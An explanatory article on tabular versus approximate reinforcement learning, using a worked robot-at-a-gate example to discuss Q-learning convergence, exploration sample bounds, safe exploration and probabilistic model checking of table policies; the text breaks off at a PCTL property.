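# Tabular and approximate reinforcement learning: complete exploration, verification and monitoring

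## What separates a tabular method from an approximate one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and finds itself in a new situation. Over many repetitions it learns which actions lead to high total reward, without being shown the correct ones. Control engineers study much the same problem, but call the learner a "controller" and its surroundings a "process".

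A tabular method stores a separate number for each situation, or for each combination of a situation and an action. An approximate method fits a function, often a neural network, whose parameters serve many situations at once, so it returns a number even for situations the learner has never met. This choice affects how much an engineer can know about the finished behaviour. With a small table, she can check whether the learner has tried everything and then inspect what it will do in every situation. With a fitted function over a huge range of situations, she can do neither in full and has to rely on partial proofs, tests, and supervision while the system runs.

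The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), makes the same distinction. Its first part, "Tabular Solution Methods", covers problems with few enough states and actions to fit in an array, where the methods can often find exactly the best way to act. The methods in its second part, "Approximate Solution Methods", give up exactness to handle much larger problems. A recent open textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), still covers tables before deep networks.

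### States, policies and values

Tabular and approximate methods both work on Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for that transition. The probabilities may depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto point out that this restricts the state more than the process, because the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a wet floor made a robot more likely to skid, the robot's state would have to include whether the floor was wet.

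A policy is the rule that gives the action in each state. In general it is a set of probabilities, π(a | s), though in many cases it simply names one action per state. The learner looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If every run is sure to end, γ can be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

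The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the return to expect when starting in s and following π. The value of a state-action pair, Qπ(s, a), is the return to expect after taking a in s first and following π from then on. These values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averaged over all the possibilities. In symbols:

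Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′) ]

There is one such equation for each state, so an MDP with n states gives n equations in n unknowns. For the best achievable values, which carry a star, the average over the policy's actions gives way to a maximum:

Q∗(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

A policy that always takes an action with the highest Q∗ is optimal. Buşoniu, De Schutter and Babuška (2010), in *Approximate dynamic programming and reinforcement learning*, prefer Q-values to state values because turning state values into a policy requires a model of the transitions to look a step ahead. With Q-values, one only compares the values of the available actions. Q-values take more storage, because there is one for each state-action pair instead of one for each state.

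### A robot at a gate

A small example makes all of this concrete. A robot begins at Start and has to pass a gate. At Start it has one action, "advance", which brings it to Gate with probability 0.9 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.1. At Gate it can go through "fast" or "slow". Each step costs 1, and a crash costs a further K. Goal and Crash end the run, have no actions, and so have value 0. The complete MDP fits in eight rows:

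| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | advance | Gate | 0.9 | −1 |
| Start | advance | Start | 0.1 | −1 |
| Gate | fast | Goal | 0.95 | −1 |
| Gate | fast | Start | 0.04 | −1 |
| Gate | fast | Crash | 0.01 | −1 − K |
| Gate | slow | Goal | 0.90 | −1 |
| Gate | slow | Start | 0.099 | −1 |
| Gate | slow | Crash | 0.001 | −1 − K |

Going fast gets the robot through at the first attempt more often, and crashes it ten times as often. Since there is only one real choice, there are only two policies that name a single action per state, "always fast" and "always slow". With γ = 1, the Bellman equations for "always slow" are

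V(Start) = −1 + 0.9 V(Gate) + 0.1 V(Start)

V(Gate) = −1 + 0.099 V(Start) − 0.001K

The pair of equations for "always fast" has the same first equation, but the second is V(Gate) = −1 + 0.04 V(Start) − 0.01K. If the crash penalty K is 10, Start has a value of −2.30 under "fast" and −2.35 under "slow", so "fast" is slightly better. If K is 100, the values are −3.24 and −2.45, so "slow" is clearly better. The two policies are equally good when K is about 15.5. The optimal policy therefore depends on the penalty chosen by whoever specified the rewards.

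### One update on a table

That calculation used the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learner usually does not have them; it has only the transitions it lives through. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q∗ from those alone. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each pair, starting from arbitrary numbers. Every time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it changes one entry:

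Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the brackets make up the target, a new estimate of the pair's value. The whole bracket is the gap between the target and the stored number, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the learner closes. Buşoniu and colleagues explain that the target is a single sample of the average on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q∗, so the learner uses the one outcome it observed in place of the sum over all possible outcomes.

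The robot's learner needs a table with three entries, one for advancing at Start and one each for going fast and going slow at Gate. This table of values is separate from the eight-row table above, which describes the world and which the learner has no access to. Suppose K = 100, α = 0.1 and all three entries begin at 0. For the first trial, an engineer places the robot directly at Gate, where it goes fast and crashes. The reward is −101 and the crash ends the trial, so the entry for "fast" moves a tenth of the way from 0 to −101, which makes it −10.1. The other two entries stay at 0.

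The next run begins at Start, and the robot advances to Gate. The target for that step is −1 plus the larger of the two Gate entries, which are −10.1 for "fast" and 0 for "slow", so the entry for advancing moves only to −0.1. The crash has not lowered the learner's estimate for Start because the learner has not yet tried "slow", whose entry is still 0. With enough visits to every pair and a suitably shrinking step size, these three entries converge to Q∗, each through its own updates.

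### The same update on shared parameters

An approximate method replaces the table by a function Q̂(s, a; w), where w is a list of adjustable parameters, or weights. In a neural network these are the strengths of the connections. Q-learning carries over in this form:

w ← w + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′; w) − Q̂(s, a; w) ] ∇Q̂(s, a; w)

The bracketed term is the same gap as before. The new factor at the end, the gradient, lists how strongly each weight influences the value of the pair just tried, and the learner changes each weight in proportion to that influence. Because the learner now changes weights instead of a single table entry, each update also changes every other value that depends on those weights.

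For the robot, take the simplest function that shares anything. Let one weight, w₁, count towards all three pairs, and let a second, w₂, count only when the robot goes fast. Then advancing is worth w₁, going slow is worth w₁, and going fast is worth w₁ + w₂. Both weights start at 0. After the same crash, both influence the value of "fast" equally, so both drop to −10.1:

| Pair | Correct value (K = 100) | After one crash, table | After one crash, shared weights |
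|---|---|---|---|
| Start, advance | −2.45 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Gate, fast | −2.10 | −10.1 | −20.2 |
| Gate, slow | −1.34 | 0 | −10.1 |

The update has also changed the learner's estimates for two actions it did not take. This would be useful if a pothole in front of the gate had caused the crash, because the robot would then be at risk at any speed, and generalising from the first crash could help it avoid a second. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2024) describes tabular methods as often wasteful of data because a table carries nothing over between related state-action pairs. In this example, however, the speed itself caused the crash, so the changes to the other two estimates are misleading.

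More experience does not fully repair the damage either. The correct values of advancing and of going slow are −2.45 and −1.34, and the function has the single number w₁ for both. Whatever that number becomes, at least one of the two is wrong. Sutton and Barto describe this as the general condition of approximate methods, which typically have far fewer weights than states: making one state's estimate more accurate makes others less so. Somebody then has to decide which errors matter. Their usual measure, for a policy whose state values the learner is estimating, is

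error(w) = Σₛ μ(s) [ Vπ(s) − V̂(s; w) ]²

where μ(s) is a weight for each state, often the share of time the learner spends there. With a table no such choice arises, because every error can go to zero.

Sutton and Barto demonstrate this weighting on a random walk. A thousand states lie in a row, and each step jumps between 1 and 100 places left or right, with every jump equally likely. Leaving the row gives a reward of −1 at the left end and +1 at the right. They sort the states into ten groups of 100 and let each group share one value. The correct values form nearly a straight line, and after 100,000 runs the learned values form a staircase across it. In the outer groups, the learned value also differs from the plain average of the group's correct values. In the leftmost group, the walk visits state 100 more than three times as often as state 1, so the shared value lies closer to the correct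 value of state 100.

Function approximation also changes the target. Correcting one entry in a table leaves the estimates for other states unchanged, but with shared weights, an update to Q̂(s, a; w) usually also changes the values at s′, which the learner used to compute the target. The update rule does not account for this change in the target, which is why Sutton and Barto call it a "semi-gradient" method, and the estimates can diverge under some patterns of updating. Even so, Google DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which used the semi-gradient form of Q-learning, learned to play 49 Atari video games from screen images and matched or exceeded human level on a large fraction of them.

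A table is the special case of a fitted function where no two state-action pairs share a parameter. Each pair then has its own weight, so the update to the weights reduces to the update of a single table entry. Sutton and Barto leave the proof as an exercise.

### Storage and size

Textbook definitions tend to mix how the learner stores its values with how many states there are. *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Szepesvári, 2009) introduces the tabular case as one where the MDP is small enough to store one value per state in main memory, and presents function approximation as a way of compressing the table when it no longer fits. This explains why people usually switch from tables to approximation, but it doesn't cover fitting a function to a small problem or using a table for a problem with infinitely many states.

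The second question is whether the state space is enumerable, meaning here that a computer can list every state and do some work on each in the time available. A space may fail this test because it is infinite, as when a state includes a continuous quantity such as an angle or a speed, or because it is finite but too large. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

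| | Enumerable states | Non-enumerable states |
|---|---|---|
| **Table** | The robot at the gate, with one entry for each of three pairs | An electric motor with a continuous state, controlled from values on a finite grid |
| **Fitted function** | The 1,000-state random walk with ten shared values | Backgammon, as the neural network of the program TD-Gammon plays it |

The motor is hard to classify because its designers replace a continuous range of states with a finite grid (discretisation) and then treat the grid as the whole state space. Buşoniu and colleagues, who use such a motor as their worked example, class the method as approximate. This is correct for the real motor, since each stored number has to serve for all the states around it, but the same numbers form a complete, ordinary table for the gridded model. The ten-group random walk is similar, except that its thousand original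 states remain available, so the shared values can be compared with the correct ones.

The two questions bear differently on safety work, which includes verification, testing and monitoring. Verification shows that a safety property, such as "a crash has probability below 0.01", holds for all the cases it covers. Testing runs the policy on a sample of cases and looks for failures. Monitoring tracks the policy while it is in use, and raises an alarm or intervenes when something goes wrong.

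Whether an engineer can verify a policy by checking every state depends first on the columns of the grid. She can evaluate a neural network in each of 1,000 states about as easily as she can read 1,000 entries from a table, and either way she gets a complete list of what the policy does. For the motor, she can read every entry in the table without checking any state between the grid points.

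## When has a tabular learner explored everything?

An engineer can read a table in full, but whether its entries are correct depends on how they were obtained. If she has a complete model of the problem, she can use dynamic programming to compute every entry without acting in the world. A reinforcement learner has no model, so it must try every action in every state, and it learns only about the outcomes that happen to occur.

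### Sweeping a known model

Value iteration, the simplest form of dynamic programming, recomputes the whole table again and again. Each sweep goes through all the state-action pairs and replaces every entry with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q∗, using the entries from the sweep before. For the robot at the gate, with a crash penalty K of 100, the sweeps give:

| Sweep | Start, advance | Gate, fast | Gate, slow |
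|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.10 |
| 2 | −2.09 | −2.04 | −1.20 |
| 3 | −2.29 | −2.08 | −1.31 |
| Limit | −2.45 | −2.10 | −1.34 |

After one sweep the table already ranks "slow" above "fast". The model has a row for the crash, and the sweep weights that row by its probability of 0.01, so no crash has to happen first. Later sweeps carry the effects backwards, so the entry for advancing reflects the danger at Gate only from the second sweep on.

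Policy iteration, another form of dynamic programming, alternates between computing the values of the current policy and switching to better actions. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, cite a bound on the number of steps it needs to reach an exactly optimal policy, of order SA log(1/(1−γ))/(1−γ), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10,000 states, five actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 23 million steps, ignoring constants. The result is exact only for the model, so if the model omits the crash, the computation will not account for it.

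### The convergence theorem for Q-learning

Without a model, the standard guarantee is the theorem that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved for the update rule that Watkins had introduced three years earlier. It assumes finitely many states and actions, a table with one entry for each pair, a discount factor below 1, and rewards that stay within some fixed limit. Let αᵢ(s, a) be the step size the learner uses the i-th time it tries action a in state s. These step sizes lie between 0 and 1, and for every pair they must satisfy

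Σᵢ αᵢ(s, a) = ∞  and  Σᵢ αᵢ(s, a)² < ∞

Then, with probability 1, every entry Q(s, a) converges to Q∗(s, a). The result also holds for γ = 1 if every run is sure to end, so it applies to the robot.

Since each step size is below 1, their sum can be infinite only if the learner tries the pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition. They concede that it may seem strong, but argue that in a random world no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. The order of the tries doesn't matter, and a transition doesn't have to begin where the last one ended, so an engineer may place the robot directly at Gate.

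Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the learner's history into a card game. Each card records one transition and its step size, and the deck has the newest card on top and the table's starting values at the bottom. To take action a in state s, a player searches down the deck for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards beneath it. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting value, and the game ends. Watkins and Dayan show that the best achievable returns in this game, played with the first n cards, equal the entries in the learner's table after n updates. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real problem,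 so the table approaches Q∗.

### What the conditions mean for a finite run

Every real run is finite, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any entry after a finite number of steps. A learner could leave a pair untried for its first billion steps and still meet the theorem's conditions, provided it tried that pair often enough later. The conditions still help show what can go wrong.

The infinite sum of step sizes ensures the learner can move away from a bad starting value. If the step sizes for a pair were 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, they would sum to only 0.111, and the entry's arbitrary starting value would keep 89% of the weight however long the learner continued.

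The finite sum of squares ensures that the noise dies out. A constant step size of 0.1, as in the previous section's example, breaks this condition. Suppose the entry for "slow" has reached its correct value of −1.34 when the robot has one of its rare crashes. The target is −101, so the entry drops to about −11.3, and for some time afterwards going fast looks better in the table. With a step size of 1/i on the i-th try, the entry is the plain average of all its targets, so a single crash changes it less as the number of tries grows. Many practitioners still keep the step size constant, because a learner with tiny steps adapts slowly if the environment changes.

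Any fixed crash penalty satisfies the limit on rewards. But the theorem applies equally to a penalty of 10 and a penalty of 10 million, although the larger one makes the table's entries swing far more and take far longer to settle. The theorem also assumes a table, and Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

### A machine-checked proof

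Some published convergence proofs in this field have been wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites an erratum to a peer-reviewed paper whose major result was false, and a textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in its first. Zhang used Lean 4, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof), to prove that Q-learning converges, and he describes this proof as the first of its kind. Earlier work in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle covered dynamic programming and a general theorem on random iterations. The theorem implies that one version of Q-learning converges, but nobody had formalised this step.

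Zhang's theorem makes different assumptions from the 1992 theorem. The learner must follow one fixed policy under which it can reach every state-action pair from every other, and its visits must not fall into a fixed cycle. In a finite problem, these conditions guarantee that the learner visits each pair infinitely often, so one can establish this by checking a property of the environment and the policy. The step size at time t is 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, and depends on the total time elapsed rather than the number of visits to the pair. Zhang attributes the limit of 2/3 to his proof technique.

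Requiring a fixed policy excludes most learners in use, because they change their behaviour as their estimates improve. Zhang expects that covering them will need major changes to his framework. Like the older theorem, the checked one describes only the limit, so an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop.

### Trying an action without seeing what it can do

The obvious check on a finite run is a visit count N(s, a) for each pair. A positive count shows that the learner has tried the action there, but it may still have missed some of the outcomes. Going fast at the gate ends in a crash with probability 0.01, so the chance of no crash in 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For going slow, the chance of no crash in 100 tries is 0.90. So in about a third of runs with 100 tries of each action, the learner never sees a crash. It will then usually prefer "fast", which is the wrong choice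 when K is 100.

To see at least one crash with 95% confidence, the learner needs enough tries n that 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. The smallest such n is 299. The same calculation, turned round, gives an upper limit for an event that has not occurred. Suppose n independent tries have passed without a crash, and the unknown crash probability is p. A clean record of this length has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this at 5% or more satisfies

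n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three" for the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability after n tries without a failure. A hundred tries without a crash are compatible with a crash probability of up to about 3%, and a thousand with up to about 0.3%. The rule assumes that the tries are independent and that p stays the same, so it may not hold if, for example, the gate wears out.

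A table has many pairs, and 95% confidence for each one separately isn't much when there are 50,000 of them. If every pair had one outcome of probability 0.01 and the learner made 299 tries of each, it would still miss that outcome in about 2,500 pairs. To have a 95% chance of missing none, it is enough to reduce the chance of a miss in each pair to 0.05/50,000, or one in a million:

| Probability of the outcome | Tries to see it in one pair (95%) | Tries per pair to see it in all 50,000 (95%) |
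|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 138,149 |

Covering all pairs at once multiplies the number of tries by less than five, because that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The rarity of the outcome matters much more, because the number of tries is proportional to 1/p.

### Why random exploration fails

These counts assume that the learner can reach each pair as often as needed. In a chain of 30 steps, for example, there might be two actions at every position, one that moves the learner a step forward and one that returns it to the start. A learner that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin needs 30 heads in a row to reach the end.

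Let Eₖ be the expected number of steps from the start to position k. From position k, one more toss either moves the learner to k + 1 or sends it back to begin the whole trip again, so

Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ + 1 + ½ Eₖ₊₁, which gives Eₖ₊₁ = 2Eₖ + 2

With E₀ = 0, the values are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, which gives Eₖ = 2^(k+1) − 2. For k = 30 this is 2³¹ − 2, or a little over two billion steps. An average visit count would hide the problem. After a million random steps, the 60 pairs average almost 17,000 visits each, but about half of the steps were taken at the start, and position 20 has probably never been visited.

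Random exploration meets the convergence theorem's condition here, because given unlimited time it visits every state-action pair infinitely often. But it can be very slow, even when a wrong action sets the learner back only one state. Szepesvári describes a chain of n states where two of the three actions move the learner back one state and the third moves it forward. Choosing actions at random then takes an average of 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps to get from one end to the other, or about 3.2 billion for n = 30.

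The most common remedy is the ε-greedy rule, which follows the current estimates most of the time and acts at random with a small probability ε. In the chain, this can make exploration slower. If resetting gives a small immediate reward, the learner's estimates soon favor resetting, and with ε = 0.1 it moves forward only one time in twenty. The expected time to reach the end is then around 10³⁹ steps.

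The chain has no randomness, so a systematic learner can explore it easily by trying each action once in each state. Szepesvári gives a procedure for any deterministic problem, in which the learner repeatedly goes to the nearest state with an untried action and tries it. Reaching that state takes at most n − 1 steps and trying the action takes one more, so trying all m actions in all n states takes at most n²m steps. For the chain, this bound is 1,800 steps, and the procedure actually takes 495.

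### Optimism

When outcomes are random, trying each action once in each state is not enough, and the learner has to decide which state-action pairs to try more often. R-MAX, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz (2002), does this by counting visits and deliberately overestimating the pairs it has tried too few times. The learner builds a model as it goes and always follows the best policy for its current model. Until it has tried a pair a chosen number of times, the pair is marked "unknown" in the model, and trying it is assumed to lead to the highest possible reward at every step from then on. After that, the model uses the observed frequencies and rewards instead.

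That policy either collects nearly as much reward as the model predicts, which means it is close to the best possible, or runs into an unknown pair, which gives the learner data it was missing. In the chain, the learner heads forward because the untried actions lie there. Szepesvári classes R-MAX among the algorithms that, with high probability, behave clearly worse than optimal for a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

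The threshold must be high enough that the learner is likely to see rare events. After 100 tries of "fast", there is still a 37% chance that its model contains no crash.

Other algorithms use a gradual form of the same idea, which researchers call "optimism in the face of uncertainty". When there is only one state and the learner merely chooses among actions, the algorithm UCB1 scores each action by its average reward plus a bonus:

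average + R √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of steps so far, n is the number of times the learner has tried this action, and R is the limit on the size of a reward. After 1,000 steps with R = 1, an action tried ten times gets a bonus of 1.18, and one tried 900 times gets 0.12. UCRL2 extends this to MDPs by placing intervals around the learned transition probabilities and planning with the most favourable model within them.

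Optimism does not lead to complete coverage and was not designed to. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The learner then values an unknown state-action pair at 100, the highest possible return. If the pair is 200 steps away, with no reward on the way, discounting reduces this value to about 13. A learner that already earns 0.2 per step, for a total return of 20, stays where it is and never explores the pair. This is the correct decision under those rewards, but if the rewards later change, the table contains no information about the part the learner skipped.

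### Reward-free exploration

Reward-free exploration is for cases where the rewards may change or are still undecided. The learner first explores without any reward, aiming to collect data good enough for planning under whatever reward function comes later. Once someone supplies the rewards, the learner plans from the stored data without exploring further.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related advantage of all methods that learn a model. The model can often be reused for new tasks without collecting more data. If the robot's learner has estimated the eight transition probabilities well, an engineer who changes the crash penalty only has to solve the Bellman equations again. If the learner kept only the three entries of its Q-table, the change makes all of them out of date, and they don't record how often the robot crashed.

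Data that must serve every possible reward function have to be more accurate than data for a single one, because a later choice of rewards may depend on the transitions where the estimates are poor. Even then, no exploration method can collect much data in a state that every policy reaches with a probability of one in a billion or less. This is harmless for most purposes, since no policy will spend much time in that state either. It matters more when the state is a disaster and the safety property limits its probability to one in ten billion.

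### How many samples are enough?

The most favourable setting for a learner is what Chen and colleagues call a generative model, usually a simulator that returns a sample transition for any state-action pair on request. The learner doesn't have to work out how to reach a state, so only the statistical question remains. An online learner has to reach every state through its own actions, while an offline learner is limited to a fixed record of past transitions, including any gaps in it.

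With a simulator, the plainest method is to draw the same number of samples from every pair, estimate the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and solve the estimated model by dynamic programming. Zurek and Chen prove that this finds a policy within ε of optimal in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the total number of samples is of order

SA log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

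The rewards have to be known and lie between 0 and 1. For the problem with 10,000 states, five actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound without constants and the logarithm is 50,000 × 10⁶ × 100 = 5 × 10¹² samples, or 100 million for each state-action pair. A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would need 58 days to generate them. Zurek and Chen also give an explicit constant. With that constant, the logarithm and δ = 0.05, the bound rises to about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ samples, which would take the same simulator about 3,600 years. The constant is a by-product of the proof and probably much too cautious, but even the smaller figure is for a problem that fits easily into a computer's memory.

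The factor SA is there because a table shares no information between pairs, so each needs its own samples. The factor 1/ε² is usual for averaging, where halving the error takes four times the data. The discount factor matters because it sets the horizon, roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 in this case, and the number of samples grows as H³. Values can be as large as H, so the estimate for one step has an error of about H/√n after n samples. Over H steps these errors could add up to H²/√n, which would require H⁴/ε² samples per pair. The exponent is 3 rather than 4 because the return cannot be highly uncertain at all H steps. The logarithm is there because the estimates must be right for all pairs at once, as it was for the 50,000 rare outcomes.

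Zurek and Chen prove that no method that fixes its sample counts in advance can beat this bound by more than a constant factor. They also report gaps in a 2013 proof by Azar and colleagues, which claimed a lower bound of the same form for adaptive methods, those that choose each sample based on earlier ones. The lower bound they list as valid for adaptive methods has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ). Ignoring constants, adaptive sampling could therefore reduce the number of samples in the worked example by at most a factor of about 4.6. These bounds are for the hardest problems of a given size. A problem without randomness, like the 30-step chain, needs only one sample per state-action pair.

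"Within ε of optimal" refers to returns from every starting state. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this is a stronger requirement than a good return from one fixed distribution of starting states. It is still weaker than knowing the model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) had already shown that the model-based method can find a near-optimal policy from fewer samples than the model has entries, when many of the estimated probabilities must be poor. An engineer who wants to know whether crashes have probability below 0.01 can't tell from a guarantee about returns unless the rewards penalize crashes heavily enough for them to affect the return noticeably.

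Penalizing them heavily increases the number of samples needed, because the bound requires rewards between 0 and 1. When K is 100, the robot's rewards range from −1 to −101. Scaling them to fit divides every value by 100, so an error of 0.1 on the original scale becomes 0.001, and the number of samples rises by a factor of 10,000.

### Exploring without harm

Crashes are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine each of these counts includes tries that do harm. Trying "fast" 299 times gives the learner a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, and causes about three crashes on average. The convergence theorem requires infinitely many tries of every action, including the worst ones. Optimism adds to the danger because R-MAX assigns the highest value to whatever the learner has not tried, which for a robot at the top of a staircase may be stepping over the edge.

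Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reverse this assumption. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, treats an unvisited state as unsafe until measurements elsewhere show otherwise. It works on a finite MDP with known, deterministic transitions. Each state has a safety value that the learner doesn't know, which must stay above a threshold h and which it can measure, with some noise, only by visiting the state. They demonstrate the method with a rover that explores unknown terrain on digital elevation models.

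To judge a state before visiting it, the learner must be able to assume that nearby states have similar safety values. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, turns the measurements so far into a range of plausible values for each state. A constant L limits how fast the safety value can change with distance. If l(s) is the lower end of the range at a state s that the learner already counts as safe, then another state s′ at distance d(s, s′) is safe as well when

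l(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose a rover's safety value is the steepest slope it can manage minus the slope of the ground, in degrees, with h = 0 and L = 2 degrees per metre. If this value is at least 5 degrees where the rover stands, all ground within 2.5 metres is safe.

The rover enters a state only if the state is safe, can be reached from the current safe set, and allows a return to that set through safe states. Without the return condition, the rover could drive into a hollow with no safe way out. Among the states that meet these conditions, the algorithm looks for those where a favourable measurement would let it declare more states safe. It sends the rover to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement, and updates the ranges. It stops when no such state remains or when the uncertainty has fallen to a chosen tolerance ε.

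Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores fully without entering an unsafe state, and they believe this is the first such result for MDPs with a safety constraint. The set of states it must find starts with an initial set known to be safe. It grows by repeatedly adding every state that passes the tests of safety, access and return when the safety values are known to within ε, until no more states can be added. SafeMDP finds at least this set, and it adds only states that it could also have added if it knew the safety values exactly.

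The definition excludes a safe plateau beyond a belt of steep ground, however rewarding the plateau might be, and a safe valley that the rover could enter but not leave. The learner's values for state-action pairs in those places stay at their initial settings, so the conditions for convergence to Q∗ fail for the problem as a whole. An engineer can still restrict the rover to the explored region and solve that smaller, self-contained problem.

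The assumptions also exclude many real hazards. The learner can't infer a state's safety from nearby states where safety values jump, as at the edge of a cliff. Turchetta and colleagues call it impossible to keep every visited state safe without some prior knowledge of the kind these assumptions provide. The method also doesn't fit the robot at the gate, where even the slow action leads to a crash once in a thousand tries. No action at Gate is certain to be safe, so the learner can only choose how much risk to accept for the data it collects.

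## How is a policy stored as a table verified?

Good exploration leads to a policy with a high return, but even a policy with the highest return can still crash too often. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines the safe learning problem as finding an optimal policy that also satisfies a formal specification. An engineer with a finished policy only has to check whether it satisfies the specification. If the policy is a table and she has a finite model of the world, she can calculate the answer.

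Suppose the specification for the robot at the gate requires that a run starting at Start have a crash probability below 0.005. We first assume that the eight-row model of the robot is exact.

### Scanning the table

The engineer first has to stop the robot's learning, because further updates could change the policy after the check. She also has to specify which action the robot takes when two Q-values tie. The policy is then a list of states with one action for each.

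Some requirements concern single decisions, such as "never go fast when a person is standing at the gate". To check these, she goes through the list and compares each action with those forbidden in that state. With 10,000 states this takes 10,000 comparisons, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. The scan needs no transition probabilities, and it covers even the states the robot never enters.

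Checking a limit on the crash probability takes more than scanning the table. Both "fast" and "slow" can end in a crash, so neither is forbidden outright. A robot that fails to get through also returns to Start and tries again, so the risk builds up over several attempts.

### Combining the policy with the model

Once the policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no actions. If the policy π chooses at random among several actions, the chain uses the average of their transition probabilities:

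P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

Researchers call this the chain that the policy induces on the MDP. The robot's two policies induce these chains:

| State | Next state | Under "fast" | Under "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Gate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Start | Start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gate | Goal | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gate | Start | 0.04 | 0.099 |
| Gate | Crash | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The rewards no longer appear. The crash penalty K influenced which policy the learner preferred, but it does not affect how often a given policy crashes.

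### Finding the reachable states

The engineer next finds every state the robot can reach. She starts with the initial states, adds every state that a transition of positive probability leads to, and repeats this for the new states until no more appear. If the robot could begin anywhere, all states count as initial. If the specification forbids crashes altogether, this search is enough to check the policy, because a crash is possible exactly when Crash is among the reachable states.

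A second search runs backwards from Crash and finds all the states from which a crash is possible. All other states have a crash probability of exactly 0. These include Goal, because the run ends there.

### Solving for the crash probability

Let x(s) be the probability of ever crashing from state s. It is 1 at Crash and 0 wherever the backward search has ruled a crash out. In every other state, it is the average of the crash probabilities one step later:

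x(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) x(s′)

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy with γ = 1, a reward of 1 for entering Crash, and no other rewards. For "slow" the equations are

x(Start) = 0.9 x(Gate) + 0.1 x(Start)

x(Gate) = 0.001 + 0.099 x(Start)

The first equation gives x(Start) = x(Gate), since the robot is sure to reach the gate eventually. Substituting this into the second equation for "slow" gives x(Start) = 0.001/0.901, or about 0.0011. For "fast", the second equation is x(Gate) = 0.01 + 0.04 x(Start), so x(Start) = 0.01/0.96, or about 0.0104. Only "slow" meets the limit of 0.005.

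With a penalty K of 10, "fast" has the higher return, so a learner that had explored everything and found the exact optimum would fail this check. The engineer could raise the penalty and train again, or she could write "slow" into the table and repeat the calculation. If the limit were 0.001, neither change would help, because even "slow" crashes slightly more often than that.

The backward search is necessary because the equations alone can have more than one solution. Suppose the robot had a third action at Gate, "wait", which leaves it where it is. Under a policy that always waits, the equation for Gate is x(Gate) = x(Gate), which every number solves. The search shows that this robot can't reach Crash, so x(Gate) is 0.

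### PCTL, PRISM and Storm

Engineers usually leave these steps to a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a model and a formal property and computes whether the property holds. Two widely used ones are PRISM and Storm. Both accept properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which combines statements about how a run unfolds with limits on their probability. The robot's requirement is

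P<0.005 [ F "crash" ]

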